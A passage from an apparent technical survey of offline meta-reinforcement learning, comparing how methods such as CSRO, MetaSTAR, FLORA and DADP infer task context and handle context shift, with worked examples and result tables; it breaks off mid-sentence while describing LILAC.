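Their method, BOReL, combines the repaired data with an offline form of VariBAD. It runs the encoder over every partial history in the log, adds the resulting belief to the logged state, and trains a Q-function on these enlarged states. They tested it in seven domains and predicted ambiguity in four, where performance was poor without relabelling or replaying. In the other three, where the informative transitions overlap, the repair made little difference. In one of the four ambiguous domains, a point robot had to find a goal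 on a semicircle. Without relabelling, the agent's belief settled on the first point of the semicircle it reached. With relabelling, the agent searched along the semicircle in its first episode and went straight to the goal in its second, although the logged agents had mostly learned to run to one known goal.

Even after the repair, BOReL does worse when the logged data is narrow. On a version of the same task with a four-legged agent, its return was 171.8 when the logged episodes started from all over the area and 99.2 when they all started from one point. Adding CQL, a conservative way to train the critic, raised these returns to only 176.0 and 112.4.

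### The shortcut and the context shift

An encoder can learn to recognise the policy that collected the data even when the log identifies the environments. The probability of a logged context window is the product of the probabilities of each action under the behaviour policy, each reward and each transition. If every task had its own policy, the encoder can infer the task from any of the three, and training favours whichever is easiest to use.

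Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context Shift Reduction for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, show the result on a point robot whose goal lies on a semicircle. Every logged trajectory heads for its own goal, so the encoder can identify the task from the direction of travel. At test time, the agent usually starts by acting on a randomly drawn z. It sets off in an arbitrary direction, the encoder infers that the goal lies that way, and the agent keeps going. This mismatch between the context windows in the log and those that the deployed policy produces is called context shift.

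*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* describes the shift as a change in rewards and transitions. In the example with two targets, the pooled log contains only small costs near s = 5, because only B's controller goes there. An agent that explores task A and reaches s = 5 incurs a cost of 25, which is not in the log for that state. The paper treats this shift as separate from MDP ambiguity. The shift would not arise if one shared policy had collected the data for all the tasks.

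Researchers measure the drop in performance by testing the same agent twice, once giving its encoder a context window that a behaviour policy recorded on the test task and once letting the agent collect its own. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on FOCAL, the distance-based contrastive method, and on an offline version of PEARL.

| Method and environment | Supplied context | Self-collected context | Gap |
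|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL, point robot | −4.4 | −14.9 | 10.5 |
| FOCAL, half-cheetah speed | −45.7 | −69.5 | 23.8 |
| Offline PEARL, point robot | −5.1 | −17.8 | 12.7 |
| Offline PEARL, half-cheetah speed | −123.0 | −162.8 | 39.8 |

The score with supplied context is the less realistic of the two, since a competent policy for a new task seldom exists in advance. Even a perfect encoder could show some gap between the scores, because the supplied context comes from an agent that had already learned the task and may contain more evidence than the first steps of an agent new to it.

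### Training on contexts from other policies

Some methods make the training contexts more like those the agent will produce. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision* (2021) introduces SMAC, which first trains a policy, a critic, an encoder and a reward decoder on the logged data. It then runs the policy in the environment with random latents and records the trajectories without rewards. For each new trajectory, SMAC picks a training task, infers the latent from that task's logged history, and uses the decoder to fill in the rewards. It adds the labelled trajectory to that task's data, so the encoder trains on behaviour from the policy that will later collect the context.

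SMAC's relabelling resembles BOReL's, but uses a learned reward instead of a known one. SMAC assumes that tasks share their dynamics, that the reward decoder remains accurate on states outside the logged data, and that the agent may interact with the environment before training ends. Because of the last assumption, SMAC is not offline learning as defined here, and Gao and colleagues object to the amount of online data it needs.

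GENTLE avoids the interaction by building artificial transitions for its encoder (*Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations*, 2023). The policy being trained chooses new actions in logged states, and learned models of each training task predict the rewards and next states. GENTLE therefore depends on these models being accurate for actions that may not appear in the task's log, a weakness it shares with CORRO's generator.

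The ablation tested training tasks with context that the agent gathered itself in one trajectory. Without relabelling, the four-legged robot with a varying direction had a return of 207. Relabelling without the policy's new actions raised it to 438, and the full method reached 596. On a half-cheetah that must run forwards or backwards, the return rose from 91 to 1,526. The standard deviation there was 727 without relabelling, so some runs probably learned the task and others failed. Relabelling did not help on the point robot, where the return was −12.8 without it and −13.5 with it.

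### Penalising information about the policy

Other methods leave the contexts alone and change the encoder's loss. CSRO, the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps FOCAL's distance loss and adds a penalty on the mutual information between z and the state–action pair. The pair stands in for the behaviour policy, because a log with one policy per task gives no direct way to represent the policy. A second network q learns to predict a transition's latent from s and a alone, and the penalty is

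E[log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)] − E[log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ)],

where zⱼ comes from a randomly chosen transition. The penalty is large when the state and action predict their own transition's latent much better than other latents, and it is zero when they don't help. The encoder and the predictor train against each other.

CSRO assumes that a latent can identify the task without being predictable from s and a. This is impossible in the example with two targets, because the position, near 0 or near 5, determines the task. A latent that identifies the task must therefore carry at least log 2 (0.69) nats of information about the position, and driving the penalty to zero would remove all information about the task from z. The distance loss counteracts this, and the weight on the penalty, which Gao and colleagues set between 10 and 50 depending on the environment, determines how much information remains.

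Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same aim through the actions. The mutual information between z and the behaviour policy equals the policy's entropy minus its entropy given z. The encoder cannot change the first term, so it should maximise the second, making the logged actions as hard as possible to predict from z. Their method, ER-TRL, trains a generative adversarial network in which a generator produces actions from s, z and random noise, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from logged actions. ER-TRL then computes the covariance matrix Σ of the generated actions and adds −½ log det Σ to the encoder's loss. It also keeps a distance loss, because a constant z would maximise the entropy.

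Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues prefer this entropy term to CSRO's penalty because CSRO models z given s and a as a Gaussian. But the log-determinant formula makes a similar assumption, that the generated actions are Gaussian. Suppose experts who can feel a push c of +1 or −1 play a = −s − c, plus noise with variance 0.01. In a given state, their actions have variance 0.01 if z reveals c and 1.01 if z reveals nothing. The formula therefore puts the entropy gained by removing c from z at ½ log 101, or 2.3 nats, although the true gain cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The experts' actions depend on the push because it matters, and the entropy term penalises the encoder for capturing this dependence.

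With context taken from the log, ER-TRL scored 72.6 on a half-cheetah with a varying target speed, against 69.3 for FOCAL and 66.5 for CSRO. On a four-legged robot with a varying goal, it scored 79.1, above FOCAL's 61.4 but below the 82.2 of the offline version of PEARL. Context from the log involves no distribution shift, so ER-TRL's gains over FOCAL and CSRO must come from something other than resistance to shift.

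### How much policy information should go

Gao and colleagues argue that test returns are the same for every exploration policy only if z is independent of that policy. Complete independence is too strict a requirement, because a correct belief depends on the policy through the evidence the policy produces. In the earlier motor example, an agent that stands still learns nothing about the motor's strength, so its belief should stay wide. If z had the same distribution whichever policy collected the context, it would be as uninformative after vigorous movement as after standing still.

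A more reasonable quantity to minimise is the policy information that remains in z once the task is known, I(Z;X_b | M) in the earlier notation, where X_b is the state–action part of the data. Minimising it doesn't penalise a latent for identifying the task, but on its own it still allows the shortcut. If each task has only one controller, an encoder can recognise the controller by its gait and give all its windows the same latent, which then contains no policy information beyond the task. Exposing the shortcut requires a log with several policies acting in the same task and similar behaviour in different tasks, which policy replaying provides. DORA's debiasing term, covered in a later section, addresses the same problem when the context changes during use.

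Nakhaei and colleagues also criticize CSRO's loss for never modeling how rewards and dynamics depend on the task. Removing information about the policy that collected the data does not ensure that the encoder learns about the task.

### Learning from predictions: MetaSTAR

A world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions, supplies this missing training signal. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaSTAR, a method built around a world model. A variational autoencoder compresses each state and the previous reward into a latent observation, and a transformer predicts the next latent observation from the sequence of latent observations and actions. At the end of the window, a learned query gathers information from the whole sequence to produce z, and FOCAL's distance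 loss separates the z values of different tasks.

The policy trains on both logged and imagined transitions. To generate the imagined ones, the world model is given a real segment from a task and continues it with the policy's own actions. A conservative critic then lowers the values of imagined actions that the log does not support, because the policy can otherwise learn to exploit the model's errors.

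Qian and colleagues argue that predicting outcomes forces z to describe the environment, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. One theorem states that if the prediction loss is at most ε nats, the distributions of z under any two behaviour policies in the same task differ by at most √(2ε) in total variation. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.5. MetaSTAR's training stops reducing this loss at 1 nat to guard against posterior collapse, and at 1 nat the bound is 1.41. The proof also assumes that a small prediction loss keeps z close to a single distribution per task under any behaviour policy, which is nearly the conclusion. The next-step predictor does not receive z, so the prediction loss affects z only through the weights of the shared transformer, while FOCAL's loss, which permits the shortcut,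 acts on z directly.

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Removing the world-model loss lowered returns in most of the eight test environments, most visibly on the four-legged robot with a varying direction and in tasks with sparse rewards. Removing the previous reward from the input hurt more when the agent collected its own context than when the context was supplied, so the reward seems to be important evidence when the agent's own behaviour is unfamiliar.

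### Choosing what context to collect

The agent can also reduce the shift by collecting better context. CSRO starts with random actions instead of acting on a random initial z, computes z from the result, and then updates z as it continues. Gao and colleagues tested this strategy separately from CSRO's penalty. MetaSTAR also begins with random actions.

| Self-collected context | Point robot | Half-cheetah speed | Walker physics |
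|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | −14.9 | −69.5 | 247.5 |
| FOCAL with random first steps | −11.8 | −60.9 | 253.3 |
| CSRO's penalty only | −9.2 | −68.5 | 319.7 |
| CSRO's penalty and random first steps | −6.4 | −48.4 | 344.2 |

On the point robot, each change helps by itself, and the gains roughly add up. On the half-cheetah, the penalty does almost nothing until the exploration changes too. With both changes, the score is −48.4, close to the −45.7 that FOCAL reached with supplied context. But random steps lowered the half-cheetah score of a version of BOReL without known rewards from −56.1 to −90.1. Training a dedicated exploration policy on the log also lowered CSRO's scores, to −13.2 on the point robot and −87.9 on the half-cheetah, presumably because such a policy explores well only near the logged states.

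IDAQ, the method of *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation*, uses FOCAL's training and filters the context during testing. The agent tries latents from different training tasks, one trajectory at a time, and keeps the trajectory with the highest return. The logged policies were good at their own tasks, so a successful trajectory probably resembles the data that trained the encoder. A variant discards unfamiliar trajectories, which it identifies by the prediction error of an ensemble of dynamics models. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues object that the filter's threshold is hard to set and that the filter may reject every trajectory on a task unlike any in training.

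Gao and colleagues found that IDAQ beat CSRO on the point robot (−5.2 against −6.4) but lost on the half-cheetah (−60.9 against −48.4) and the walker (297 against 344). When the point robot received a reward only within 0.2 of the goal, IDAQ scored 6.5 and CSRO 0.8, since random steps seldom reach the goal. IDAQ's success depended on having training goals near the test goal. About four of the 30 training goals on the semicircle were within 0.2 of each test goal. IDAQ's score fell to 1.1 when they removed these nearby goals, and to 0.4 when they reduced the reward radius to 0.05.

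### The remaining gap

Qian and colleagues tested several remedies with both supplied and self-collected context, so their gaps can be compared. Each environment had 30 training tasks and 10 test tasks, with three random seeds. Each table cell shows the return with supplied context, the return with self-collected context, and the gap in brackets. UNICORN, described earlier, counts as a remedy because its reconstruction loss also trains the encoder to predict outcomes.

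| Environment | FOCAL | CSRO | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, direction | 194 / 115 (79) | 141 / 109 (32) | 210 / 140 (70) | 236 / 230 (6) |
| Half-cheetah, speed | −36 / −57 (21) | −38 / −57 (19) | −32 / −56 (24) | −33 / −60 (27) |
| Walker, physics | 116 / 84 (32) | 28 / 54 (−26) | 103 / 117 (−14) | 140 / 139 (1) |
| Point robot, sparse reward | 28 / 5 (23) | 13 / 4 (9) | 40 / 6 (34) | 42 / 21 (21) |
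| Half-cheetah speed, sparse reward | 242 / 196 (46) | 169 / 137 (32) | 238 / 212 (26) | 296 / 260 (36) |

MetaSTAR nearly closes the gap on the ant, where it also has by far the best return. On the ordinary half-cheetah it has the largest gap of the four methods and the lowest self-collected return, although the differences are within the noise. CSRO's gap is smaller than FOCAL's in every row, but this is misleading because it is mostly due to CSRO doing worse with supplied context.

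Removing policy information may also remove information about the environment. CSRO's loss is FOCAL's loss plus a penalty on policy information, and supplied context involves no shift for that penalty to correct. With supplied context, CSRO scored below FOCAL in all eight environments that Qian and colleagues tested, by a wide margin on the ant, the walker and the half-cheetah with sparse rewards. This is consistent with the penalty removing useful information, but a poorly tuned penalty weight could also explain it.

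CSRO did much better in the tests by Gao and colleagues than in those by Qian and colleagues, and differences in how they collected the data may explain part of the gap. For the simulated robots, Gao and colleagues recorded trajectories from policies saved after at least 50,000 training steps. Qian and colleagues used each agent's entire training experience, including its early exploration. Early exploration probably looks similar in every task, so including it weakens the link between behaviour and task and leaves less for CSRO's penalty to correct.

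Tasks with unfamiliar goals remain hard for all these methods. After several episodes of adaptation, MetaSTAR's return on the ant was 269 for directions inside the training distribution and 59 for directions outside it. For the half-cheetah with sparse rewards, the corresponding returns were 269 and 142. MetaSTAR also took longer to train than the other methods, for example 23.5 hours on the half-cheetah compared with 17.0 for FOCAL.

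### When the representation moves during training

An encoder that keeps changing can disrupt the policy even if it describes only the environment. Most of these methods alternate between updating the encoder and the policy, on the assumption that returns will improve as long as the encoder raises I(Z;M) and the policy uses a sound offline algorithm. *Scrutinize What We Ignore* (2024) questions this assumption because each encoder update also changes the inputs that the policy and critic have been training on, a problem the paper calls task representation shift.

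In the push example, suppose the encoder outputs ĉ = −2c and the policy has learned a = −s + ĉ/2, which cancels the push exactly. An update then flips the sign, so that ĉ = 2c. FOCAL's loss depends only on the distances between latents, so the flip doesn't change it. The unchanged policy now plays a = −s + c, which doubles the push. With a push variance of 4, the average cost rises from 1 to 17, while a policy that ignored the context would have an average cost of 5. If the update only moves the encoder from −2c to −1.8c, the cost rises to 1.04, which the policy can easily correct.

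The paper proves that returns can improve steadily if the encoder's updates are suitably limited, and reports that controlling how often the encoder updates, and on how much data, improves performance. Limiting the updates adds no overhead at deployment, but it has to be balanced against learning a good representation. In the ablation described earlier, Feng and colleagues froze Ada-Diffuser's latent network early, and the agent did worse than it did with no latent. ER-TRL has the same difficulty within its loss, since its generator must imitate the logged actions given a z that changes at every step. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues found that updating the generator and discriminator several times for each encoder update helped.

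## Choosing actions from an inferred context

Most of the methods described so far pass the inferred latent z to an offline learning algorithm as part of the state. The agent can also use its uncertainty about z to decide how to explore, or use z to steer a generative model that produces the actions.

### Adding the latent to the state

If z identifies the task, any offline algorithm can use the pair (s, z) as its state. For example, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning for a single task. The algorithm avoids the usual overestimation by evaluating only logged actions. With z added, it trains three networks.

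The value network V(s, z) minimises the average of

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s, a, z) − V(s, z),

over logged states and actions, where 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. Suppose that in some state 10% of the logged actions are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Then V is 0.1 for τ = 0.5, 0.5 for τ = 0.9 and 0.92 for τ = 0.99.

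Training the Q-network minimises the average of (r + γV(s′, z) − Q(s, a, z))². This squared error averages over the possible next states, so Kostrikov and colleagues keep V and Q separate to make a high V reflect good actions rather than lucky transitions.

The policy then maximises the average of

exp(β(Q(s, a, z) − V(s, z))) · log π(a | s, z),

so it imitates logged actions and gives more weight to the better ones. With β = 3, each good action in the example counts about 20 times as much as a bad one, and the policy chooses a good action 69% of the time instead of 10%.

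The best τ depends on the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes tuning it offline as a key challenge. Adding z makes this harder because a single τ has to suit every task in the log, even when their data vary widely in quality.

### How errors in the latent inflate values

Implicit Q-learning can still overestimate the value of logged actions if z is wrong. In the push example, suppose c is +1 in half the tasks and −1 in the rest, and the log comes from experts who could feel the push and played a = −s − c. If the encoder gives every task the same z, the action −s − 1 seems to have an average cost of 1, because it appears in the log only when the push is +1. The action −s + 1 seems equally good, because it appears only when the push is −1. An agent that takes either action without knowing the push has an average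 cost of 3, while ignoring the push and playing −s would give an average cost of 2.

Many other offline methods train the critic on the target r + γQ(s′, a′, z), where the policy chooses a′ using z. Errors in z can then lead the policy to choose actions that are not in the log. If the experts' actions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and an error in z shifts the policy's action by 0.5, that action is five standard deviations from the experts' mean, and the critic is likely to overestimate its value. A new task's z may also lie outside the range of z seen in training, in which case Q(s, a, z) is an extrapolation even if the log contains a in state s.

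### FLORA: lowering uncertain estimates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference*, studied how these errors grow when the critic has separate parts for dynamics and rewards. Their method, FLORA, writes the reward as φ(s, a, s′, z)·W(z), the product of a feature vector and a vector of reward weights. The value is then

Q(s, a, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·W(z),

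where ψ is the expected discounted sum of future features. Tasks with the same dynamics can share what the network has learned about ψ.

In a simulated drawer-closing task for a robot arm, with good data, this split helped the policy adapt faster. In a door-closing task with more mediocre data, the value estimates diverged and the policy collapsed, even though it had stayed close to the behaviour policy. The paper attributes this to errors in ψ for actions missing from the logged data, which it calls feature overgeneralization.

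FLORA trains two copies of ψ and treats their disagreement as a sign that an action is unfamiliar. For each feature, the training target uses

mean + α · √(sum of the two squared deviations from the mean), with α between −1 and 0.

If the copies estimate 10 and 14, the target uses 12 for α = 0 and about 9.2 for α = −1. FLORA chooses α with a bandit algorithm that raises a value's probability if the return rises after that value is used and lowers it if the return falls. It can therefore be more cautious when actions missing from the logged data do badly than when they do well.

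The training algorithm's listing does not show how FLORA obtains this return. Measuring it in the environment would make training not fully offline, and estimating it from the critic would bring back the overestimation. The correction also has two weaknesses. Lowering a feature lowers Q only if the feature's reward weight is positive, which the loss for W does not require. Both copies of ψ also receive the same z, so they can agree on a wrong value when z is wrong but similar to those seen in training.

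FLORA therefore also tries to improve z. It passes a sample from a Gaussian through a chain of invertible functions of the form z + u·l(w·z + b), where l is a smooth function and u, w and b are learned. The resulting belief can have several peaks. This helps if, for example, the push is either +1 or −1, because a single Gaussian centred on 0 would assign much of its probability to pushes that never occur.

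FLORA had the highest average success rate on all eight robot-arm tasks, though often by less than the margin of error. The ablation suggests that the correction for unfamiliar actions prevents collapse. The accompanying theorem adds little, because it shows only that FLORA has a smaller upper bound on its distance from the optimal policy than an ordinary Q-function, and the distance itself may not be smaller.

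### One guess, one sample or the whole belief

An agent can act on the mean of its belief, on one sample from it, or on the whole distribution. In the push example, the mean is enough. If the belief has variance v, acting on the mean gives an average loss of 1 + v. The squared difference between a sampled push and the true push averages 2v, so acting on a sample gives an average loss of 1 + 2v.

| Transitions seen | Variance of the belief | Cost using the mean | Cost using a sample |
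|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.47 |

In this example, every action reveals the push equally well, so sampling only adds noise and using the whole belief has no advantage over using the mean.

When the agent has to search, it matters whether it acts on the average of the possible goals or on one sampled from its belief. Suppose a goal lies at one of ten points on a semicircle, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only on reaching it. The average of the ten points lies inside the semicircle, where there is no goal, so an agent that heads there receives no reward and may learn nothing. An agent that samples a goal walks to one of the points, updates its belief and, if the goal wasn't there, tries another in the next episode. If each trip rules out one point, finding the goal takes 5.5 episodes on average.

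PEARL, the method of Rakelly and colleagues, explores by sampling a context from its inferred distribution and acting as though that context were correct. What a sample represents depends on how the encoder was trained. If the encoder was trained to reconstruct the data, a sample may represent a possible environment. PEARL trains its encoder through the critic, so a sample may instead represent a value function.

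An agent that plans with the whole belief can walk along the semicircle and check every point in one episode. *VariBAD* reports that, in a grid with a hidden goal, the Bayes-optimal agent did as well from the second episode onwards as a policy that knew the goal, whereas posterior sampling needed six episodes. An agent that uses posterior sampling also never chooses an action whose only benefit is information, such as reading a map on the wall, because it assumes it already knows the goal.

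A policy that receives the belief's mean and variance, as in VariBAD, can learn such behaviour. A recurrent policy can also learn it by storing the belief in its hidden state, but *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that such policies may struggle when exploring takes many steps and looks very different from solving the task. An agent can search ahead with a learned model instead of learning a policy, as in *VariBASed* (2026), which uses a variational belief. The paper warns that a naive objective that mixes model learning with reward seeking makes the learned transitions, rewards and belief too optimistic.

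### What a log can teach about searching

Acting on the whole belief is harder to learn offline, because the agent has to learn how to act while uncertain and expert logs rarely contain examples of this. In the semicircle example, each expert knew its goal and walked straight to it. At the start of an episode the agent's belief is spread over ten points, but each direction appears only in the log of the task whose goal lies that way. The critic therefore learns to predict a reward of 1 for every direction, although each has only a one in ten chance of leading to the goal. The logs also contain no examples of an agent finding a point empty and moving on to the next.

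BOReL's reward relabelling corrects the value to 0.1, and *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* reports much better exploration with its offline approach than with methods based on Thompson sampling. But relabelling cannot add movements that are missing from the logs. If no logged agent walked along the semicircle, a conservative algorithm will avoid that path. Logs whose episodes start from many places help because they contain pieces of such a path.

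Sampling a context requires less from the log than planning with the whole belief, because the agent only needs to know how to solve each task once it has guessed which one it is in. Expert logs contain that information. With narrow data, sampling may therefore work better in practice, even though planning with the whole belief is better in theory.

### Generating actions by denoising

Logged data from many tasks can contain several very different good actions for the same state. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian may average them, so if half the logged robots passed a pole on the left and half on the right, it may steer into the pole. Diffusion models can represent both choices. During training, they mix a logged sample x₀ with standard normal noise ε,

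xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε,

where ᾱₖ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level k rises. A network learns to predict ε from xₖ and k. To generate a new sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in a series of steps. The sample can be an action or a whole plan of future states and actions.

Ni, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *MetaDiffuser*, used the latent as a label for this process, much as an image generator uses a caption. Their encoder learns by predicting next states and rewards. The diffusion model then learns to generate plans from expert logs, with the label removed at random in some training examples. At deployment it combines two noise predictions,

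ω · ε(xₖ, z, k) + (1 − ω) · ε(xₖ, no label, k),

so a weight ω above 1 exaggerates the effect of the label. The agent takes the first action of the plan and then generates a new plan.

MetaDiffuser can exploit errors in a learned model even though it has no critic that bootstraps from its own estimates. It steers each denoising step towards plans with a high predicted reward, and such plans may be physically impossible. It therefore also steers away from plans whose states differ from the predictions of a learned dynamics model. (The paper prints the term for this difference with a plus sign, which would increase the difference.) Adding the dynamics term raised the return from 293 to about 356 on the one-legged Hopper with varying physics, and from 210 to 248 on the four-legged Ant with a varying direction.

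The label is essential. Without it, a diffusion model trained on the same mixed logs scored only 104 on Hopper and 53 on Ant. The quality of the supplied context mattered less, since it is used only to identify the task. When a random policy rather than an expert collected the context, MetaDiffuser's return fell by about 10% on Hopper and 14% on Ant.

### DADP: starting from a shifted distribution

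DADP, the method of Wang and colleagues that learns its latent from another episode of the same task, puts z into the noise itself:

xₖ = √ᾱₖ · (x₀ − z) + z + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε.

At the highest noise level, the noised sample is z + ε, so denoising starts from a Gaussian centred on z instead of 0, and each task has its own starting region. This requires z to have as many dimensions as a state and an action combined.

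DADP also changes what the network predicts. Rearranging the formula gives xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x₀ plus the term

(1 − √ᾱₖ) · z + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε,

and the network learns to predict this whole term. It therefore has to work out the latent as well as the noise. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues multiplied z by 0.1 (0.05 on Ant) before adding it. On Half-Cheetah, scales from 0.1 to 1 gave returns near 4,100 on training tasks, but a scale of 5 reduced the return to 405.

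The shifted start should make denoising easier because the model begins closer to the right actions. On the two-legged Walker2d, cutting the number of denoising steps from five to one lowered an ordinary diffusion policy's score from 3,722 to 158, while DADP's score fell from 3,991 to 2,830. Using fewer steps could help robots that have little time to compute each action.

### Ada-Diffuser: refining the latent while denoising

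Ada-Diffuser has a different problem, because its encoder needs a measurement from the future to meet a condition of the identifiability theorem. In the second stage of training, Feng and colleagues train a diffusion model to work around this by generating a block of time steps in order, with more noise on later steps, so that the near future is denoised before the distant future.

Training includes the safeguard against posterior collapse mentioned earlier, which pushes the encoder's latent to reconstruct each noisy measurement xₜ better than the prior's latent does. With L_post and L_prior as the squared errors of these two reconstructions, this "contrastive improvement loss" is

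L_rel = log(1 + exp(log L_post − log L_prior + m)).

Here m is a small margin, and training treats L_prior as a constant in this term so that it cannot lower the loss by making the prior's reconstruction worse. With m = 0, the loss simplifies to log(1 + L_post/L_prior), which is 0.69 when the two errors are equal and 0.41 when the encoder's latent halves the error. The total loss is L_post + 0.1 · L_prior + 0.1 · L_rel. The paper's appendix instead gives max{0, L_prior − L_post}, which would penalise the encoder for reconstructing better than the prior, so the version above is presumably the intended one.

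At deployment, the model generates a stand-in for the next measurement by "zig-zag sampling":

1. It draws a latent for time t from the prior and uses it to remove part of the noise from xₜ.
2. The encoder reads the clean history, the half-denoised xₜ and an even noisier version of xₜ₊₁, and outputs a refined latent.
3. The model uses the refined latent to remove the remaining noise from xₜ.

The stand-in cannot contain new evidence about the wind, because the model generated it from the past. In the drifting push example, an agent with a long history estimates the latest push with a variance of 0.55. One more real reading would lower this to 0.44, but a reading generated from the agent's own belief would not lower it on average. The benefit must come from using the past better, for instance by giving the encoder the kind of input it was trained on.

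Feng and colleagues tested both steps on Half-Cheetah with a wind that changes at every step. The table shows the linear probe's errors in recovering the wind (lower is better) and the model's returns when it generates full plans and when it generates only actions.

| Version | Probe error | Return, plans | Return, actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.18 | −73.5 | −52.9 |
| Without refinement | 0.28 | −82.0 | −60.7 |
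| Without zig-zag sampling | 0.23 | −91.6 | −56.1 |
| With the true next measurement | 0.12 | not reported | not reported |

Both steps improve the latent and the return but add roughly 20–30% to computing time. Removing refinement damaged the latent most, but removing zig-zag sampling lowered the planner's return more, probably because zig-zag sampling also changes how the model generates the plan.

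### Why a better latent need not give a better policy

DADP's ablation shows a larger disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared ways of using the latent on the same four robots and 25 training settings as before, plus five new settings per robot within the training range. The table gives the return on the training settings, then on the new ones. For the first two robots, the percentage is the share of training settings where the policy reached 60% of the expert's return.

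| Version | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No latent | 3722 / 2852 (40%) | 3509 / 2496 (80%) | 1634 / 1701 | 2955 / 3394 |
| Latent from recent context, as an input | 2093 / 1617 (0%) | 3740 / 2594 (80%) | 1265 / 1345 | 2527 / 2764 |
| Latent from another episode, as an input | 3394 / 1813 (28%) | 3603 / 2744 (76%) | 1710 / 1760 | 2650 / 3229 |
| Shifted start only | 3356 / 1908 (36%) | 3533 / 3012 (84%) | 1629 / 1687 | 3031 / 3527 |
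| DADP | 3991 / 3015 (44%) | 4100 / 3055 (96%) | 1643 / 1711 | 3117 / 3495 |
| DADP with a latent trained on true labels | 4014 / 2540 (44%) | 3846 / 3152 (88%) | not reported | not reported |

On new Walker2d settings, the diffusion policy without a latent scored 2,852, while the policies that received the latent z as an ordinary input scored 1,617 and 1,813. Taking the training context from another episode made it possible to identify the setting almost perfectly from the latent, but raised the return on new settings by only 12%.

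The version without a latent is a stronger baseline than its name suggests, because it reads the last 16 steps of history and can infer the physics from them. During use, the encoder computes z from the same number of recent steps, so the latent adds little or no new information and can only make what the policy already has easier to use.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary conditioning is weak because the network has to reach every setting's actions from the same starting noise. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the version without a latent also starts from that noise and does better. A latent that identifies the 25 settings almost perfectly may let the policy memorise a separate gait for each one, which gives it little guidance for settings in between. The Walker2d results fit this account. With the better latent as an input, the gap between training and new settings grew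 from 476 to 1,581. The gap was also large, at 1,474, for the latent trained on true labels, which included each setting's identity. On Half-Cheetah, however, the better latent narrowed the gap, and the latent trained on true labels gave the best return on new settings.

On Walker2d, the shifted start alone accounted for less than half of DADP's gain. Most of it came from also training the network to predict the shift, which raised the return on new settings from 1,908 to 3,015. Predicting the shift may act as an additional training signal that forces the network to extract the physics from its history.

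DADP's advantage over the version without a latent is less certain on new Walker2d settings. In the ablation, DADP scores 3,015 and the version without a latent scores 2,852, but DADP scores 2,834 in the paper's main comparison, with a standard deviation of 285 across seeds, and 2,765 in another test. The advantage is more convincing on Half-Cheetah, where DADP scores 3,055 against 2,496 in the ablation and 3,001 in the main comparison.

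A policy can also fall short when its context is exactly right. Ni, Hao and colleagues gave MetaDiffuser the true task parameters in place of its learned latent. The return on Ant rose from 248 to 283, but an expert trained on each task scored 314. In five of the six environments, the true parameters closed about a third to a half of the gap to the expert. In the sixth, a simple navigation task, they closed most of it, raising the return from −4.48 to −4.02 against the expert's −3.97. The remaining gap must have other causes, such as the diffusion model, its guidance or the limited number of training tasks.

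## Following a context that changes during use

Most of the methods above assume that the latent describes one fixed task. When the wind shifts or the floor changes, part of the context window becomes out of date. An agent can adapt by using only recent transitions, learning how the hidden context tends to change, or both.

### How long a window to read

In the push example, suppose the push stays constant for 50 steps and then jumps to a new, independent value with the same variance of 4. The agent gets no signal when the push jumps. It averages its last n readings, y = s′ − s − a, and chooses its actions to cancel that average.

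Long after a jump, noise is the only source of error in the average, and it adds 1/n to the cost. Soon after a jump, when the window holds k new readings and n − k old ones, the expected cost is

1 + 1/n + 8(1 − k/n)²,

because the difference between two independent pushes has variance 8. On the first step after a jump the cost is about 9. That is well above the 5 of a policy that ignores the push, since the agent is cancelling a push that is no longer there.

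| Readings in the window | Average cost, no jumps | Average cost, jump every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 3.77 |

A window of four is best here. If the push jumped every 500 steps, the best length would be 14. An agent that knew when each jump happened and restarted its belief then would have an average cost of 1.16, so most of the remaining loss comes from not knowing that a change has occurred. A learned encoder can do better than a plain average by giving recent transitions more weight or reacting to a shift in the readings.

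### Learning how the context moves between episodes

If changes follow a pattern, the agent can predict the next context before it has any new evidence. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, studied hidden parameters that stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes according to an unknown transition rule. Their method, LILAC, trains online, but later offline methods share its main idea.

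LILAC gives each episode i one latent zⁱ. An encoder infers it from that episode's whole trajectory τⁱ, and a decoder predicts the states and rewards from it. The objective is an ELBO whose KL term is

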